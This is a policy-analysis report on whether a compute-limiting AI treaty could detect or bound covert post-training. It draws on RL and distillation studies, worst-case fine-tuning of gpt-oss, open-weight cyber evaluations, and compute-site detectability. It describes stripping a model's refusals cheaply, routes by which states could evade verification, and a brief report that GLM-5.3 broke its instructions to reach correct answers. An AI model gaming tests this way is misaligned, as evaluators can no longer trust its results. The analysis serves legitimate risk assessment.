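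The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code, which makes the criticism of OpenAI's code-only data less worrying. But the 6.9 points include everything other than a better base model: more RL, better RL methods and longer thinking. They also come from an industry that shares its results and has no limit on post-training compute. A small secret programme would probably progress more slowly. But if a treaty closed off pretraining, researchers who now work on it might move to post-training and speed up progress there. Ivanov is unsure whether the trend would hold under a cap for much the same reason.

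### How much comes from longer thinking

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of extra computation when the model is used. He argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer thinking.

Ord compared a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the model he assumed it was built from, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plotted the newer model's benchmark scores against the length of its answers and drew a line through them to estimate what it would score if it wrote as little as the older model. Any advantage that remains at that length comes from the training itself, and the rest comes from writing up to 30 times more.

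On a set of hard maths problems, the training itself added 6 percentage points and longer answers added another 28. The corresponding gains were 9 and 15 points on a test of graduate-level science, and 4 and 45 on a set of competition problems. Longer answers therefore accounted for between 63% and 92% of the improvement. The comparison covers one pair of models and three benchmarks, and the older model had already had some post-training.

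Results from other models suggest that RL does more than lengthen answers. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that o3 outperforms o1 at the same response time and cost. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scores 137.1 on Epoch AI's index, 4 points above the original, with the same base model and without R1's long reasoning stage. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, though, and the update may also write longer answers.

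The split between gains from RL and gains from longer thinking matters less for a treaty than it might seem. RL teaches a model to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, so a state that wanted the benefit of longer thinking would still need the training. Longer thinking does increase the compute needed to use the model afterwards. Davidson and colleagues observe that this matters little to someone who only wants to demonstrate an ability, because a single use takes little compute. A government with a few hard research questions could generate very long answers, but running a hundred thousand automated researchers would take many more chips than the training run did.

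Ord also argues that RL is a poor use of compute. He bases this on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on a competition maths test. In one, 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. In the other, 100 times more RL raised it from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would require increasing RL 100-fold twice, or using 10,000 times the compute.

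Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL improves performance largely through longer outputs but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the slopes were estimated from only a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In a study of RL at smaller scales, one method improved more than twice as fast as another for the same growth in compute. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the total cost. These are good reasons not to plan a treaty around the figure of 10,000, but they don't overturn the broader pattern, also seen in the step from o1 to o3, that each further gain takes a multiple of the compute used so far.

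Epoch AI's other reply is that inference gets cheaper. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models, which would make the fall look faster than it is.

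This is a good reply to Ord for the commercial market. A state under a treaty would benefit less, because much of the fall in costs comes from new chips and from the new models and better algorithms that the draft treaty would restrict. It could still cut costs somewhat by training its model to reason more concisely or running it on more efficient software.

### The cost of finding the recipe

The price of a successful run leaves out the failures that came before it. Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. For every dollar spent on a final run, the companies spent about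 three to nine dollars on other research computing.

Applying those ratios to the earlier estimate of $200,000 to $8 million for 10²³ FLOP of RL gives a total of roughly $1 million to $90 million. The ratios cover pretraining as well as post-training, and they compare spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs, so the difference in FLOP is probably smaller. The total excludes salaries, which neither Denain and Wu nor Davidson and colleagues try to estimate.

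A state that copies a known method can skip some of this. It can read published papers, train on a stronger model's outputs, or benefit from knowing that something is possible. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, put a larger share of its compute into final runs than OpenAI did. Z.ai, also a follower, put in about the same share as OpenAI. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error ranges are wide.

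The compute saving is likely to be largest for abilities that published models already have, which are the least useful to a state that wants an advantage over its rivals. To develop a new ability, the state would also need compute for experiments to find a method that works. The draft could adopt a cumulative cap that counts only the compute behind the weights the state keeps, so it would miss most of these experiments. The failed experiments still need chips, so the whole programme could use several times as much compute as the run that the cap counts.

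## Whether post-training creates abilities or brings out existing ones

OpenAI's o3 far outscores GPT-4o, although their base models are about equally good at predicting text. One explanation is that the base model could already do much of what o3 does, but rarely did it, and RL made good attempts common. Researchers call this elicitation. The other explanation is that RL taught the model to do things it could not do before, which some researchers call capability creation.

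Whether post-training creates abilities or only brings out existing ones affects how far a treaty could rely on testing. If it only brings them out, inspectors can work hard to elicit a permitted model's dangerous abilities and treat what they find as the upper limit of what further training could produce. A state that secretly trained the model further would gain no ability that inspectors had not already seen at least occasionally. If post-training creates new abilities, testing the permitted model does not establish that limit.

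Strictly speaking, a language model can already write anything, because it gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore count as existing abilities only what a model can produce within a realistic budget of attempts and search. Training that makes such behaviour more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviour within reach is creation. On this definition, the same gain could be elicitation for someone who can make a million attempts and creation for someone who can make only a hundred. Li and Liu add that the name of the training method does not determine which of the two has occurred. Fine-tuning can pass on behaviour that the model would never have produced alone, while RL that keeps a model close to its starting point mostly reweights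 what it already does.

### The pass@k test

The usual way to measure reach is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Researchers average this over many problems. Suppose that a test has only two, and that RL makes a model very good at problem A but ruins its slim chance at problem B:

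| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A in one attempt | 2% | 80% |
| Chance of solving B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 2% | 40% |
| Average pass@10 | 18% | 50% |
| Average pass@256 | 99% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model appears twenty times better than the base model. From about 35 attempts onwards, the base model is ahead, because RL gave the trained model no new problems it could solve and left it unable to solve some that the base model can. If RL had created an ability, the trained model would solve some problem that the base model still failed at the largest number of attempts tested.

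A score of zero does not prove that a model can't do a task. After 64 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% (at 95% confidence), and after 16,384 failures it could still be as high as about 0.02%. In maths, a correct answer may not show ability either, because a model given hundreds of attempts may guess it.

### Evidence that RL mostly elicits

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting models in maths, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the maths models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them.

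Yue and colleagues also ran RL themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 maths problems and testing it as it went along:

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

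Single-attempt accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by 5 percentage points. Results were similar on AIME, an American maths competition. Of the 30 problems from 2024, a base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to 25 school-maths questions that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

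However, the same paper found that distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs beat its own base model at every *k*, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Any ceiling on ability estimated by testing the base model therefore applies at most to RL, and a state could exceed it by training on a stronger model's outputs.

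### Longer and broader training

These experiments used a modest amount of RL, with a few hundred steps and eight rollouts per problem in the run above. ProRL, an Nvidia project, trained a small model for 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per problem, on logic puzzles and science as well as maths and code. Its developers argued that RL does expand the range of problems a model can solve in areas where the starting model is weak.

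In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the released ProRL models with as many as 16,384 attempts on some problems. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time on the first attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead even at the highest number of attempts, so some expansion of ability seems real. Several of Wu's co-authors also work on ProRL, so the test is not fully independent, though they had little reason to play down their own method. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the comparison shows what RL adds after distillation and is weaker evidence of what it adds to a raw base model.

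ProRL's progress stalled after 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted it by raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512. More rollouts could help because they are more likely to include a success to learn from. By the pass@k formula, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts and a 40% chance in 512. An apparent limit in one RL run may therefore only reflect how widely that run searched.

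It is less clear that longer training alone helps. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that RL first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it. Wu and colleagues saw the reverse on two maths benchmarks, where the range grew partway through training but ended narrower than it began.

The best evidence that post-training creates abilities comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They invented programming puzzles, loosely based on a 2010 browser game, in a syntax that could not have appeared in pretraining data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL failed because it rewarded only complete solutions and the model never produced one. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for a while before returning to all-or-nothing scoring. The model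 solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

An inspector who tested that starting model would have made 12,800 attempts, seen no success, and set the ceiling at zero. At the study's default settings, the 450 steps alone involved about 350,000 attempts. The result has limits. In related tests, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. Partial credit is also easy to give in programming, where a computer can count the tests a program passes, but much harder to arrange elsewhere.

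### A controlled test in chess

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data most language models were pretrained on, which makes it hard to tell what RL added. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by training chess models from scratch. They first trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. Finally, they used RL to train the models on puzzles, with a reward only if every move was right. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

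For each one they plotted the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt against the logarithm of RL compute and fitted a straight line. They then looked for properties of the pretrained model that predicted the line's height and slope. The result is a joint scaling law:

*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*ref)

- *R* is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt after RL with *C* FLOP.
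- *f*(*L*) is the share solved at a reference amount of RL compute, *C*ref, which they set at 10²⁰ FLOP. It depends on the pretraining loss, *L*.
- *g*(*N*, *T*) is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It depends on the number of parameters, *N*, and more strongly on the number of pretraining tokens, *T*.

Lower loss went with better results after RL, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute grew. More pretraining data went with a steeper slope. A better permitted model would thus give a cheating state a higher starting point and also a larger return on each tenfold increase in RL. If the slope were 4 percentage points, going from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP would add 4 points, and the next 4 would take ten times as much compute again. (The law also recommends giving RL a larger share of the compute as budgets grow.)

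The same pattern appeared when Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on maths. But the law describes only the stretch before scores level off, so it doesn't show how high they can go, and someone would have to refit it for each kind of task. The largest pretraining budget in the chess experiments was also about a fifty-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's.

Because each chess position has a short list of legal moves, Shen and colleagues could see how RL changed the probability of each one. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move that was already likely. These effects partly cancelled out, which helps explain why pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. The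 model could probably have found some of the correct moves before RL if given enough attempts, since a move with a 4% probability will turn up at least once in 64 attempts 93% of the time.

### What the starting model lacks

Researchers have since studied what a model lacks before RL and whether something simpler could supply it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a base model can match an RL-trained model on a single attempt, without any training, if an algorithm steers it towards whole answers to which it already assigns high probability. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that this method helped a little on an easier maths benchmark but gave no consistent gain on AIME problems.

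Zhang and colleagues then had a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, write the solutions, but replaced its preferred next token with that of its RL-trained version wherever the two differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. The base model alone solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on one attempt, the RL-trained model 19.3%, and the mixture 18.4%. Just forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the RL-trained model always did, recovered about a third of the gain. The base model could evidently write nearly all of each solution itself, which favours the view that post-training brings out existing abilities. But the researchers needed the RL-trained model to find the right substitutions, and an inspector testing a permitted model would not have an RL-trained version to use.

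Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the question has no general answer, because the effect of RL depends on what the model can already do. If the model sometimes solves the whole task, RL can make it do so reliably. If it has the separate skills but can't combine them, RL needs at least an occasional lucky success to build on. If a skill is missing, the model will probably need other training first.

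Qu taught three small models two simple operations on strings of digits. They performed each operation almost perfectly but failed every one of 9,600 attempts at problems that mixed the two. RL then failed to improve two of the models but raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, from zero to 48% on a single attempt. Gemma improved because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RL began, as the training logs showed. The separate test had missed this. After fine-tuning on 100 worked examples of mixed problems, one of the models that RL had failed to improve solved 6% of them, and RL then raised that to 45%.

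*Select and Improve* (2026) describes the same dependence on examples, whereas in earlier experiments by Yuan and colleagues, RL taught models to combine skills without them. Gemma's result suggests that the disagreement may be explained by whether a rare success happens to occur. A state would not have to rely on chance, since it could fine-tune the model or continue pretraining before starting RL. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), adding a training stage before RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks with the same compute.

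### Long tasks

RL seems to add more to the range of problems a model can solve when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and reacting to what happens. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a search tool. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the number it could solve within 64 attempts rose from 77 to 81 out of 100, a gain of only four questions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that RL-trained agents led on four benchmarks and kept their lead as the number of attempts grew.

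The RL-trained model's individual steps were no better. Given the same situation, it chose the better action 47% of the time in a programming task and 43% in a navigation game. After a deliberate mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RL mainly improved recovery from errors and persistence over a long task.

When a model gets better at recovering from errors, it can look like it has gained a new ability. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and at each one the model has a 5% chance of making an error that ruins the attempt unless it is repaired. A model that never repairs its errors will finish about once in 28,500 attempts, which most tests would record as zero. If it learns to repair four out of five, it will finish 13% of the time, even though it makes errors just as often.

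### What a verifier could conclude

For short problems with checkable answers, sampling a permitted model thousands of times should give a fair estimate of what a modest amount of RL could make it do reliably. It would be a poor guide to performance on long tasks, or to what a state could achieve by distilling a stronger model into the permitted one. Inspectors could improve the estimate by fine-tuning the model before testing it and adding a safety margin to the result. The size of that margin is mostly guesswork, because none of these experiments used RL on a scale close to o3's.

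Even a reliable upper limit on what post-training could enable a model to do at all would leave out much of what a state might gain. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* describes RL as turning behaviours that seldom work in the base model into robust ones, and for many purposes that robustness is the valuable part. Where a computer can check every attempt, a state can run the permitted model a thousand times and keep the success, which is legal and needs no training. But if the model proposes designs that each take a laboratory a week to test, and one in 1,000 is good, finding a good one takes about 19 years on average. Covert training that raised the rate to one in two would cut the average to two weeks, even though the model could have produced the same design before training.

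## What tests of open models show about post-training for dangerous tasks

Most of the experiments on what RL adds used maths, programming, puzzles or chess. Treaty drafters would worry more about biological weapons and attacks on computer networks, and gains on maths problems may not carry over to those. Developers and government institutes have tested open-weight models on tasks closer to these, but they have seldom trained the models further first.

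### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker might achieve (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They did not publish the resulting weights. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, good RL software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could not build such a model from scratch. A state engaged in covert post-training could be in a similar position. By the earlier estimate, using the draft treaty's whole allowance of 10²³ FLOP for RL would cost between $200,000 and $8 million.

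The team first used RL to bring the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, without harming its general abilities. They then used more RL to train a biology model with a web browser and a cybersecurity model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

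| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Substantial gains on many tests | A slight gain on professional-level contests, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point ahead on one internal test and behind on the other three; about equal on outside tests | Level or behind on every test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Ahead in general, often by little | Not tested |
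| Hardest tasks | Still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Completed none of the simulated networks without hints |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk to be small, partly because other open-weight models scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Their findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

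This is less reassuring for a treaty than for a product release. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. A state already employs trained biologists, so it would care more about whether the model speeds up experts. The retrained gpt-oss also fell only slightly short of High. It did about as well as o3 on the outside tests. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to the High threshold in biology because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four tests.

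### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

The extra training barely improved gpt-oss at cybersecurity. A commercial release a year later had a very different result. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that the two share a base model and that every gain comes from post-training. The table shows its cybersecurity scores next to those of three closed models. (An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a security flaw.)

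| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits for flaws in browser software | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

Before post-training, the models were already similarly good at finding known flaws. There was more room for improvement in building exploits, where post-training more than doubled one score and more than tripled the other. On ExploitBench, post-training closed over half the gap between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5.

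Other testers have found similar levels of ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April because it could build sophisticated exploits by itself. They found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build exploits and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

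Accounts differ on which training made Z.ai's model better at hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. KrASIA reports that it was not trained as a dedicated security model, and that the ability appeared as Z.ai extended RL to longer and more varied software work. Both accounts could be partly true. If ordinary software training contributed much of the gain, a state could honestly declare such training, use an approved method and still end up with a model much better at attacking computers.

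GLM-5.3 is strong evidence that post-training can add a dangerous ability, but not that it can do so with little compute. Z.ai gives no compute figure in its model card, and reports that the cyber ability grew as the company scaled up post-training. The run may have used more than the draft's 10²³ FLOP. The two months between the releases don't show that the run used less, because Z.ai could have started the work before June.

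### Why the results differ between fields

In cybersecurity, as in maths and programming, a computer can often score RL attempts automatically, for example by checking whether the model has extracted hidden text from a practice system. ExploitBench also measures partial progress, with 16 separate checks that range from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. Partial credit like this allowed Sun and colleagues' model to learn its puzzles.

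In laboratory biology, success means that an experiment works, and testing that takes staff, materials and time. If each of the roughly 350,000 attempts that Sun and colleagues' model needed were a week-long experiment, a laboratory running 100 at once would take 67 years. Developers therefore rely on substitutes, such as written questions with answers from specialists. Training on these can teach a model to answer as an expert would, but it can't correct the model where the written answer is wrong or where success depends on something nobody wrote down.

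Biology improved much more than cybersecurity in the gpt-oss tests, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to the end of refusals and the use of the browser, so the difference doesn't necessarily contradict this explanation. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, although it already had much of the knowledge that the retrained model used to beat the expert baseline of 20%.

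The cybersecurity model had no such easy gains to make. It had never refused these tasks, and web pages helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, which are not problems specific to security. OpenAI had already trained it extensively as a general agent, so a little more training made little difference.

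Longer RL on agent tasks may still fix failures of that kind. Zhu and colleagues found that RL mainly made agents more persistent and better at recovering from errors, which fits Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3. Automatic scoring probably matters more for how far a large run can go than for the first gains from a small one. That inference rests on two quite different models from two companies, and nobody has published a comparison using the same amount of RL in both fields.

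### Government tests of newer models

Two government bodies, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), regularly compare open-weight models with closed ones. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* reported a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench for that model, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

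The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

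Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three newer and better-protected networks, as AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Moonshot says that it had reduced the model's offensive abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). (Whether a developer can make such a reduction last through further training is a separate question.)

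These scores measure the starting point that a treaty would leave available to everyone, but they provide little evidence of what a state could add to it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place. AISI made no special effort to draw out the model's full capabilities, so it expects that its results slightly underestimate them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a tougher standard, which requires worst-case assessments of open-weight models to consider what the models could do after malicious fine-tuning.

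There is less evidence on biology. CAISI checked whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. However, SaferAI, a nonprofit, found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

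One group did retrain a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, before testing it. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that an expert needed about ten hours and less than $500 of compute to cut refusals on standard tests of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. The model kept nearly all its abilities. At the chip prices used earlier, $500 buys roughly 10²¹ FLOP at most, a tenth of the amount at which the draft requires approval. The experiment did not try to add new abilities, but it shows that a treaty can't rely on refusals to block access to the abilities a permitted model already has.

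### Whether higher scores mean more harm

A high score on a security benchmark can overstate what a model would achieve against a real target. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on the tests that Z.ai used, cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, in which people could confirm only 9 of the 759 software crashes caused by AI systems as previously unknown security flaws. Automatic scoring can also reward cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the model carried out some multistage attacks but in other tests broke its instructions to reach correct answers. The simulated corporate network was also easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route its designers had included for the attacker to find.

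Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues more broadly that fears about them exceed the evidence. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the argument for banning open-weight models.

It is a fair reply to anyone who predicted immediate disaster. It is a weaker reply to concerns about covert post-training, because a month is short and a state that developed a valuable exploit would have good reason to hide it. Axios reports that Z.ai credits its models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws in real software, including some in the Linux kernel, with over 1,000 of the total critical or high in severity. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software, so even a real gain in skill doesn't lead directly to harm.

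In biology, test scores are weaker evidence that a model could cause real harm. Wallace and colleagues mostly used harmless stand-ins for steps that might hold an attacker back. A model that spots an error in a written protocol may help someone in a laboratory, but the test doesn't show that the person could carry out the work.

### An upper bound or a lower bound

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Wallace said the gpt-oss study was meant to estimate a rough upper bound on the harm adversaries could do. That is a reasonable upper bound for a criminal group, which would be unlikely to match OpenAI's engineers or its best internal RL methods. A state with more time, money and data could go further, so the study's estimate is closer to a lower bound for such a state.

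METR's review supports this reading. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR to consider an actor with more resources than the one in the study. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI never showed it the exact thresholds for High capability in biology.

Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the maximum because their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not continue pretraining on the biological text that OpenAI had filtered out. They doubted that restoring this text would bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without the same reduction in biological data. But they did not test this. They also estimated that 367 attempts per problem would raise the model's success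 rate on professional-level contests to 75%. A state searching for software flaws on its own computers could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

The lower-bound argument depends on the state's engineers being about as good as OpenAI's. That is plausible for the United States and China, but much less so for most other countries, which could spend more and achieve less. The study's age is a bigger problem. Even after retraining, gpt-oss could not complete any of the simulated networks without hints, whereas Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack as released. To learn what covert post-training could add to today's open-weight models, someone would have to repeat OpenAI's experiment on one of them.

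## Why verification aimed at large pretraining runs can miss post-training

Z.ai made GLM-5.2 far better at building exploits through post-training alone, and said so publicly. If a state did the same in secret, other states would have to detect the training from its physical traces. A large pretraining run leaves many. It occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, draws megawatts of power, and needs very fast links between chips, and the owner has to get the equipment from a handful of suppliers. A post-training run can leave much smaller traces of each kind, although RL is easier to detect than one would expect from its FLOP count.

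### Chips, power and time

A few chips can perform any number of FLOP if they run for long enough, so the table assumes that each run must finish in 30 days. The chip numbers use the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, and the power numbers use Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kilowatt per H100. The last row uses Denain and Wu's assumption that RL runs at 1 to 20% of a chip's top speed.

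| Run | FLOP | H100s needed for 30 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large pretraining run | 10²⁶ | 39,000 | 39 MW |
| DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 1.3 MW |
| The largest new model the draft treaty allows | 10²⁴ | 390 | 0.4 MW |
| The draft's whole post-training allowance, spent on fine-tuning | 10²³ | 39 | 0.04 MW |
| The same allowance, spent on RL | 10²³ | 200 to 3,900 | 0.2 to 3.9 MW |

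With chips running at 1% of their top speed, 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning takes three times as many chips as all of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. However, Scher and colleagues' pretraining figure assumes a speed they call optimistic.

A state in no hurry could use fewer chips. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen of these chips would take about 73 days to do 10²³ FLOP of fine-tuning, but between one and twenty years to do the same amount of RL. The cluster limit is therefore a real obstacle to RL but a weak one to fine-tuning.

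Other proposals start regulating at larger cluster sizes. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* requires licences for clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (roughly 100 H100s), and *Keep the Future Human* requires them above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (roughly 1,000 H100s). One hundred H100s could do the fine-tuning in 12 days.

### Three tasks for enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute treaty into three tasks:

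- preventing escape, which means keeping chips in monitored facilities from doing forbidden work;
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes to a monitored facility;
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding the existing chips that are somewhere else.

For each task, they ask what happens as better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a violation. Covert post-training reduces it all at once, because the state starts from a model that someone else has already pretrained.

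The first two tasks can still be done fairly well when a violation is small. Inspectors in a monitored facility watch every chip, so in principle it doesn't matter whether a violation uses ten chips or ten thousand. If they can't tell what the chips are doing, they can insist that the owner switch them off. New chips come from a few factories, so members could track each chip or, as a last resort, halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that small quantities are easier to divert in transit, but they find no particular quantity below which tracking stops working.

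Detecting hidden capacity fails first, because small computing sites look like ordinary buildings. Their analysis compares three sizes:

| Site | Power | Cooling | How many others look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are larger than this |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers are larger than this |
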